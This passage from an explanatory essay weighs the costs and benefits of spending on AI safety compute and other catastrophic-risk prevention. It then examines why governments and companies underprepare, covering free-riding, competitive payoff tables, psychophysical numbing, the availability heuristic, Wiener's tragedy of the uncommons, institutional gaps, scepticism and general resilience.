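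The proposals are easier to compare as shares of research compute, leaving out the compute that serves customers.

| Proposal or estimate | Safety's share of all compute | Safety's share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Not published | About 6% |
| Gan, full speed | 5% | 9% |
| Gan, constant share taken from customers | 14.8% | 23% |
| Bengio and colleagues | Not specified | At least 33% of the research budget |
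| AI Futures Project, later minimum | 25% | 83% |

### What a billion dollars must achieve

Spending any of these shares is worthwhile only if the extra work reduces the risk enough. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

The calculations above rest on very different assumptions about what $1 billion achieves. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so the last row of the table assumes, for illustration, that the company spends $10 billion on compute in the first three months and that this quarterly spending doubles every six months. Raising safety's share by ten percentage points for 18 months would then cost about $17 billion.

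| Calculation | Starting risk | Reduction in risk per $1 billion | Fraction of the starting risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 1% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 83,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | 1.85% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Gan, constant share | 75% | About 1 in 100 | About 1 in 70 |

The assumed effect of $1 billion varies by a factor of about 80,000, far more than the value of a life or the discount rate does, although the catastrophes are not identical, since losing control of AI might not kill everyone. Jones chose his figure as a plausible starting point and varied it widely. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to accept that their package would reduce the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. None of these figures is based on the observed effects of safety spending.

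If Gan's estimate is even roughly right, more safety compute is worth far more than it costs, and would still be worth its cost with one ten-thousandth of the assumed effect. Jones's baseline falls short of that test by more than half. The estimates vary too widely to determine the best budget, but they show how little a modest budget would have to achieve to justify its cost.

Jones's simple calculation leads to the same conclusion when spending removes little of the risk. The table keeps his assumptions of a 1 percent risk and 20 years but varies how much of the risk the spending removes.

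| Share of the risk removed | Worth per person | Per person each year | Share of GDP | Total for the United States each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $100,000 | $5,000 | 5.9% | $1.7 trillion |
| 10% | $10,000 | $500 | 0.59% | $170 billion |
| 1% | $1,000 | $50 | 0.059% | $17 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 | $5 | 0.0059% | $1.7 billion |

The last row is close to the $1.85 billion that donors worldwide expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Counting only the benefits to Americans, spending at that rate for 20 years would be worthwhile if it reduced a 1 percent risk by just over a thousandth of its size. In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. To be worthwhile over 20 years, that spending would have to remove about 6 percent of the risk, which is possible but much harder to take for granted.

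The one-third proposal falls between these sums. If AI research budgets totalled a hypothetical $60 billion a year, a third would be $20 billion. The safety work would pay for itself if each year's spending lowered the chance of everyone's death by about 1 in 170,000. The required reduction would be smaller if some of the money would have gone to safety anyway.

These are tests of a whole budget, and the last dollar usually does less good than the average one. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever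 came second would remove only a quarter of a point, because less risk would be left.

Because of diminishing returns, the best amount to spend on protection can be far less than the expected loss. In computer security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that under broad assumptions it never exceeds about 37 percent of that loss, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The same limit applies to Jones's curve. If spending *z* multiplies an expected loss *L* by e^(−kz), the best amount is ln(kL) ÷ k, which is never more than L ÷ e, or about 37 percent of *L*. For the $100,000 in his simple calculation, the limit is about $37,000 per person, or 2.2 percent of GDP a year over 20 years. The best amount could be much lower, and it is zero if even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm.

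Spending now can be justified even when its effectiveness is uncertain. If a $1 billion programme has a 90 percent chance of being useless and a 10 percent chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000, it lowers the risk by 1 in a million on average, more than three times the reduction needed to justify its cost. A government must choose one budget without knowing which of Jones's runs resembles the real world, so it should compare budgets by their average results across all the runs. Spending nothing is best in a third of the runs, but this does not mean there is a one-in-three chance that the government should spend nothing.

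Gan finds that compute can sometimes be divided well before anyone knows how well safety research works. In ten hypothetical cases where safety work did not also make AI more capable, one fixed division added at most 0.28 percentage points of risk compared with a division chosen with full knowledge. When safety work did make AI more capable, choosing in advance added up to 5.9 points under a similar limit on customers' losses. Even with a good division, the chance of catastrophe was still 98 percent in one case where safety research was weak.

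### Doubts about the probabilities

In Jones's simple calculation, a risk ten times smaller has the same effect as spending that works a tenth as well. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent should therefore divide every sum in its table by ten. Removing a hundredth of that smaller risk would still justify spending $1.7 billion a year, but the calculation would no longer support spending hundreds of billions.

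Jones tried to avoid depending on alarming forecasts by using risks between 0 and 2 percent, well below the survey medians. Once the units are consistent, however, his baseline model recommends spending only if the risk is above 2.4 percent, which is outside that range. Shulman and Thornley rely on Ord's estimates and assume that the risk is equal in every decade. They acknowledge that the greatest danger from AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away, which would make the risk in the coming decade smaller. The test per billion dollars avoids part of this problem because it depends on how much risk the money removes rather than on the total risk, though a small total still limits how much can be removed.

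*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises the more basic objection that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, when it might have reasons to cooperate or trade instead. This is a good reason to lower the estimated risk, but bringing it near zero would require great confidence in the argument. Jones also considers the danger of people using AI to design a deadly virus, which does not depend on the AI's goals.

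### Valuing extinction as many small risks

Economists estimate the $10 million figure from choices about much smaller risks, such as how much extra pay people demand for a riskier job or how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. If workers ask for $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, 10,000 workers together receive $10 million for one expected death. Jones's 1 percent risk is 100 times larger than that, and many people could not pay $100,000 to avoid it, however much they valued their lives.

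Jones's model partly allows for this, because each dollar given up hurts more than the one before. A person who normally consumes $56,000 a year and gives up $5,000 would feel the loss of the next dollar about 20 percent more than the loss of the first. This lowers the amount worth paying only moderately. Valuing a life at $5 million, as Jones does in one variation, would halve every sum in the simple calculation.

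Other considerations raise the value. Extinction would also end every family, culture and long-term project, and prevent all future lives, so counting it as hundreds of millions of separate deaths leaves out much of what people fear about it. Shulman and Thornley add that people may fear some deaths more than others. American and British officials have recommended a higher value for preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents, and preventing deaths from famine after a nuclear war could also deserve a higher value. The calculations also leave out people in other countries, who make up about 96 percent of the world's population.

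The same value of life is also a reason against safety measures that delay useful AI. Jones found in 2024 that people who care strongly about avoiding losses would accept at most about a 2 percent risk of extinction in return for economic growth of 10 percent a year. If AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even very cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 percent, because they would otherwise face those diseases.

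About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that, delaying it by a year would raise each person's risk of death by an average of 0.45 percentage points. For someone who counts every death equally and ignores future generations, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than that. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it doesn't add this risk of death, so it can be worth funding even if its effect on the chance of extinction is thousands of times smaller.

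## Why preparation lags, and where the cases differ

If modest spending to reduce catastrophic risks would often pay for itself, something must be stopping governments and companies from spending more. Researchers usually blame incentives, errors of judgement or badly designed institutions. Each explanation fits only some cases.

### Who pays and who benefits

Free-riding, or leaving others to pay for a public good, is a bigger problem for some dangers than for others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" problems, which a single capable party can solve for everyone, from "weakest-link" problems, in which everyone's safety depends on whoever does least. The search for asteroids is a best-shot problem, and the United States has paid for most of it. Keeping an engineered virus from escaping is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless laboratory could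 release it. AI has features of both. One company could discover a safety method that works for every developer, but a single developer who ignored it might still cause a disaster.

Protecting the ozone layer required many countries to act, and the Montreal Protocol overcame free-riding with trade restrictions and payments to poorer members. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such incentives. But free-riding is a better explanation for the convention's small budget than for its lack of inspectors, since the United States rejected inspections mainly to protect secrets.

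Future generations have no vote, and even officials who try to consider them may use a method that gives them almost no weight. Economists commonly discount future benefits by 3 to 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, one life today counts for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years, according to the lecture published by the Australian Treasury. But this cannot be the main reason for neglect, because Shulman and Thornley's package of measures passed a cost-benefit test for Americans alive now. A government that ignored future generations would still have reason to spend more.

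### Credit for a disaster that never happens

Politicians may get little reward for protecting even today's voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each vote. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

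Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. They compared counties over time instead of running an experiment, and the margin of error is wide. The true effect could plausibly be a quarter as large, in which case a dollar would still prevent more than $3 of damage.

Their results seem to show that voters care only about relief, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. More people still favored prevention after reading arguments for both sides. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

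A voter can favour flood defences without knowing which president funded them. Television crews film relief arriving, but a flood that a levee prevents gets no coverage. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If Gilens and colleagues are right, officials could get more credit for prevention by publicising it. But people can support prevention in a survey without giving anything up, and the respondents were not a random sample of the population.

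### Safety research that rivals can use

Companies also face a version of the free-rider problem. Suppose a safety method would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $40 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $200 million, but no single company would pay $100 million to gain $40 million. Economists call the benefits that go to others "spillovers."

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI safety research is especially prone to this problem. Its results are mostly ideas, which rivals can copy more easily than a factory, and a company must pay for the research before it knows whether the ideas will work. Much of the field is also basic research. Work on how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm began only in about 2023.

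Capability research produces spillovers too, yet companies spend heavily on it. One difference is that a better model can win customers for several months before rivals catch up, while a method that prevents a rare catastrophe may never win any. Trout expects competition to improve safety against frequent, visible faults. A chatbot that invents facts loses business, so companies have a reason to fix it. Competition does little to prevent a disaster that customers have never seen and cannot easily imagine.

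Some evidence suggests that AI researchers see the gap themselves. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 percent thought safety research should have higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased AI, fewer people chose the strongest answer, "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. That reading helps Trout's case for compulsory insurance, and Trout works for a company that insures AI. The difference in answers was also modest and could have other explanations.

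### How competition can lower spending

Competition can leave companies with less safety than they would prefer. In an invented example, two companies share yearly profits of $20 billion, and a full safety programme costs each of them $2 billion. If only one skips the programme, it releases its products sooner and takes $14 billion of the profits, leaving $6 billion for its rival. But each company that skips the programme adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry and cost each company $30 billion, which is an expected loss of $3 billion for each.

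| | B pays for safety | B skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| A pays for safety | A: $8 billion; B: $8 billion | A: $1 billion; B: $11 billion |
| A skips safety | A: $11 billion; B: $1 billion | A: $4 billion; B: $4 billion |

A earns $3 billion more by skipping the programme, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both skip it and earn $4 billion each, half what each would have earned if both had paid. This happens even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

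A penalty of more than $3 billion for skipping the programme would make both companies pay for it. The problem would also disappear if skipping the programme won no customers, because a company that skipped alone would then earn $7 billion ($10 billion minus $3 billion), less than the $8 billion it would earn by paying. The result therefore depends on safety work slowing a company down or making its product less attractive.

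Real companies also make this choice repeatedly and can respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier if each can check what the others do. Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its promise to pause, as we would expect from the table. But it later delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so competition does not rule out every precaution that could put a company at a disadvantage.

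The table covers only the companies. If the accident would also do $300 billion of harm to the public, each decision to skip would impose another $30 billion of expected harm that neither company counts. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so one worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5 percent of it. Lipsitch (2016) argues that limited liability and competition give people rational reasons to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are.

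Arms races work similarly, with military advantage in place of profit. This reasoning applies less well to asteroids, since no country gains an advantage by leaving one undiscovered.

### Insensitivity to the number of lives

Psychologists have looked for another cause in the way people respond to large numbers. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) reported three experiments on what they call psychophysical numbing. They expected that saving a fixed number of people would seem less valuable when many more were in danger, just as one more candle is harder to notice in a bright room than in a dark one.

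In the first experiment, 54 students judged two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each programme against a transport programme and an employment programme, not against each other, and favoured the one in the smaller camp. When later asked outright where it was better to save the lives, 44 percent chose the smaller camp, 14 percent chose the larger one, and 42 percent had no preference.

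In the second experiment, 162 students considered sending an aeroplane with water-purification equipment that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the flight 6.46 on average for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They chose to send it to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large camps 59 percent of the time. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who mistakenly thought the equipment would save more people in a small camp.

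In the third, 165 students set the minimum number of lives that a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds demanded more lives for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease with 15,000 yearly deaths, and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Yet when the same students compared three treatments side by side, most ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16 percent ranked them by the share of victims saved.

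Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two of these experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain, with mixed results. The second experiment worked both times. The first failed three times, and each time people preferred to save lives in the larger group. Numbing therefore occurs in some settings, depending on how people make the comparison. A minister who sees the expected deaths from several dangers in one table may be much less prone to it than one who considers each danger alone.

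A related finding has held up less well when tested again. In a 2007 study, people gave more to one named child than to a cause described with statistics about millions. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists one replication attempt, which found no effect.

### Judging by memorable examples

People also judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1973 with lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the sexes were reversed. When 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Later experimenters have reproduced this result. Another of the 1973 experiments found a similar bias in judgments about the position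 of letters in words, but a 1998 test with a wider set of letters did not.

The habit seems to affect judgements about real dangers. People tend to overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as murder, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes. Yudkowsky (2008), a researcher on AI risk, cites a study in which these errors correlated with coverage in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89. The coverage may not have caused the errors, since editors choose stories that readers already find striking. Later German research found that people also rely heavily on deaths among their own friends and relatives when judging such risks.

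Experience can limit people's expectations as well as raise them. Yudkowsky describes evidence that people on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst they need to prepare for. Britain seems to have made a similar mistake before COVID-19 with its low estimate for new infectious diseases.

Memorable examples can also lead governments to do too much. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that the same biases produce both panic and passivity. This fits the cycle of panic and neglect in pandemic funding, but anyone who uses these biases to explain both too much spending and too little needs to specify in advance which to expect.

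### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, offers such a theory in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). The title is a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people who share a pasture or fishery each take too much and ruin it. Communities often learn to manage a commons because they can see the damage build up and try new rules. Wiener argues that they get no such chance to learn with a rare global catastrophe.

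He gives three reasons why people neglect these dangers. No one can remember an example, so the danger seems remote. The possible victims are too numerous to arouse sympathy, an effect he calls mass numbing. The threat of punishment fails to deter, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to make it pay.

Wiener concludes that the case for acting early is strongest when people can't learn from experience, not merely when they are uncertain. A government can tolerate uncertainty about a new food additive because it can ban the additive if people fall ill, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, so governments have to compare the dangers. For instance, someone could steal or misuse a nuclear explosive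 kept ready for an asteroid.

The public often worries more than experts about dangers that make the news, but Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about dangers that have never happened. AI does not fit this prediction neatly. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. But the question covered everything from lost jobs to false information, so it is a weak test of views about catastrophe.

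Asteroids are a harder case for the theory, because Congress paid for the search even though no one alive has seen a large one hit the Earth. Wiener's supporters could answer that people had seen a similar collision. In July 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted its goal of finding the largest near-Earth objects. If the collision helped prompt that decision, then an example can be memorable without harming anyone.

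The evidence for Wiener's three causes is uneven. Judging by examples has good experimental support, and limited liability follows from ordinary company law. Mass numbing has the weakest support because experiments on it have given inconsistent results.

### Divided responsibility and interested experts

Some failures can be explained without psychological bias. Wiener blames narrow regulation partly on agencies with a single mission and limited legal authority. When a danger spans several agencies, each can reasonably regard it as someone else's job. Britain's pandemic inquiry found overlapping responsibilities of this kind. In the US government, by contrast, finding asteroids is clearly NASA's job.

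Giving one agency sole charge also has a drawback, because the agency may ignore the harm its rules do elsewhere. Wiener therefore suggests a central council that would look ahead and settle conflicts between agencies. A council without a budget or legal powers might meet without changing what the agencies do.

Slow procedures matter most when the danger changes quickly. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, argues that a government can easily change the course of a new technology but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests treating knowledge and control as separate conditions, since a government may have one without the other. Governments learned what harm CFCs did while it was still practical to control them. The European Commission proposed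 its AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after companies had released many generations of these models.

Governments also depend on experts who have a stake in the answer. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that self-interest and ordinary biases can lead public agencies to misjudge whether a scientific experiment could cause a catastrophe, and that elected politicians are unlikely to correct these mistakes. A politician who ignores an exotic danger will probably never have to answer for it, because the disaster will probably never happen.

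AI companies employ many of the people who understand their models best, and often pay them partly in shares. This gives those employees a reason to find the risks acceptable, yet some of the strongest warnings about AI have come from people who work at these companies or recently left them.

### Which explanations fit

The entries below are rough judgements of how well each explanation accounts for poor preparation.

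| Case | Free-riding | Competition | No memorable example | Weak or divided institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Partly | Strongly | Partly | Strongly |
| Nuclear war | Partly | Strongly | No | Partly |
| Pandemics | Strongly | Partly | No | Strongly |
| Ozone loss | Overcome | Overcome | Only before 1985 | No |
| Climate change | Strongly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Asteroids | No | No | Partly | No |
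| Advanced AI | Partly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |

Whether a risk had a memorable example is a poor guide to how well humanity prepared for it. Hiroshima did not prevent the nuclear arms race, and a long history of pandemics did not produce good plans for the next one. Competition and weak institutions are better guides, since both were absent or overcome in the cases of ozone and asteroids. But the table has only seven cases, and anyone filling it in already knows how they turned out, so it can provide evidence against a simple theory but can't establish a better one.

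COVID-19 is the clearest evidence that experiencing a disaster may not be enough to make governments prepare for the next one. Almost every voter and official lived through it, yet governments have given the Pandemic Fund a small part of what the G20's panel recommended, and several have cut health aid. Gilens and colleagues cite research finding that personal experience of disasters had no lasting effect on people's support for preparing. South Korea did change its laws after MERS, and the changes helped. It may have acted because it was protecting its own people with its own money. Every government can learn from a pandemic that the danger is real, but that doesn't change who has to pay for surveillance in another country.

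### Reasonable doubt

A sceptic can reply that governments neglect speculative dangers because most of those dangers are not real. New technologies regularly prompt predictions of doom, and a government that took every prediction seriously would waste a lot of money.

Before a new particle collider opened in New York State in 2000, for example, some people feared that it could create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below about 1 in 50 million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* compares this with a typical American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about, but argues that the comparison is misleading because a collider disaster would kill everyone at once. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 1 in 50 million meant an expected toll of up to 120 deaths. That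 figure was an upper limit, though. The true risk may have been zero, and the collider ran without causing a disaster.

How much caution uncertainty justifies depends on the risk. In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) proposes a rule for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate. The rule scores each choice by averaging its best and worst plausible outcomes, weighted according to how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. Farber finds that it supports strong precautions against climate change and milder ones for nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials.

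Suppose a danger could cause anywhere from nothing to $100 billion in damage, and a precaution would remove it. A $1 billion precaution is worthwhile for anyone who gives the worst case a weight above 1 percent, while a $60 billion precaution requires a weight above 60 percent. Doubt about AI catastrophe is therefore a much better argument against halting development than against paying for more research and testing. Research may also settle the doubt, as physicists tried to do for the collider before it opened.

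The most serious problem for the sceptic is that people also prepare badly for dangers that nobody doubts. Floods and hurricanes strike the United States every year, yet Healy and Malhotra found far too little spending on preparedness. Britain neglected its plans for influenza pandemics even though four had occurred in about a century. In AI, some of the executives who compete hardest say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe. The payoff table, not disbelief, can explain their spending. Doubt may still explain why many legislators and voters have not forced them to spend more.

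### General resilience

Others accept that catastrophes will happen but doubt that anyone can predict which ones. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1980s that societies become safer mainly by trial and error, and that wealth and flexibility protect them better than elaborate defences against imagined dangers. COVID-19 offers some support for this view, since Britain had planned for the wrong disease and the vaccines depended on research that scientists had begun for other purposes.

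Suppose a country faces five disasters, all equally likely and equally harmful. A plan that halved the damage from one of them would prevent 10 percent of the total expected damage. If the same money spent on hospitals, food stocks and communications reduced the damage from every disaster by 15 percent, it would be the better investment. But if one disaster accounted for half of the expected damage, a plan that halved the damage from that disaster would prevent 25 percent of the total, making the specific plan the better investment.

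General resilience also works mostly after a disaster has begun. Hospital beds would not have kept CFCs out of the stratosphere, and food stocks cannot stop a missile launch. Trial and error works only if people survive to try again, which is why Wiener treats extreme catastrophes differently from regional ones. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2011) concludes that only measures tailored to each kind of catastrophe are likely to bring much improvement. It mainly covers liability and regulation for disasters such as oil spills, so its conclusion supports tailored rules more directly than tailored stockpiles.

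A country can plan for specific risks and also build general resilience, and some measures help against several risks. Stored food would help after a nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, all of which could ruin harvests. But general resilience is no easier to fund than a specific plan, because spare capacity also looks like waste until a country needs it.
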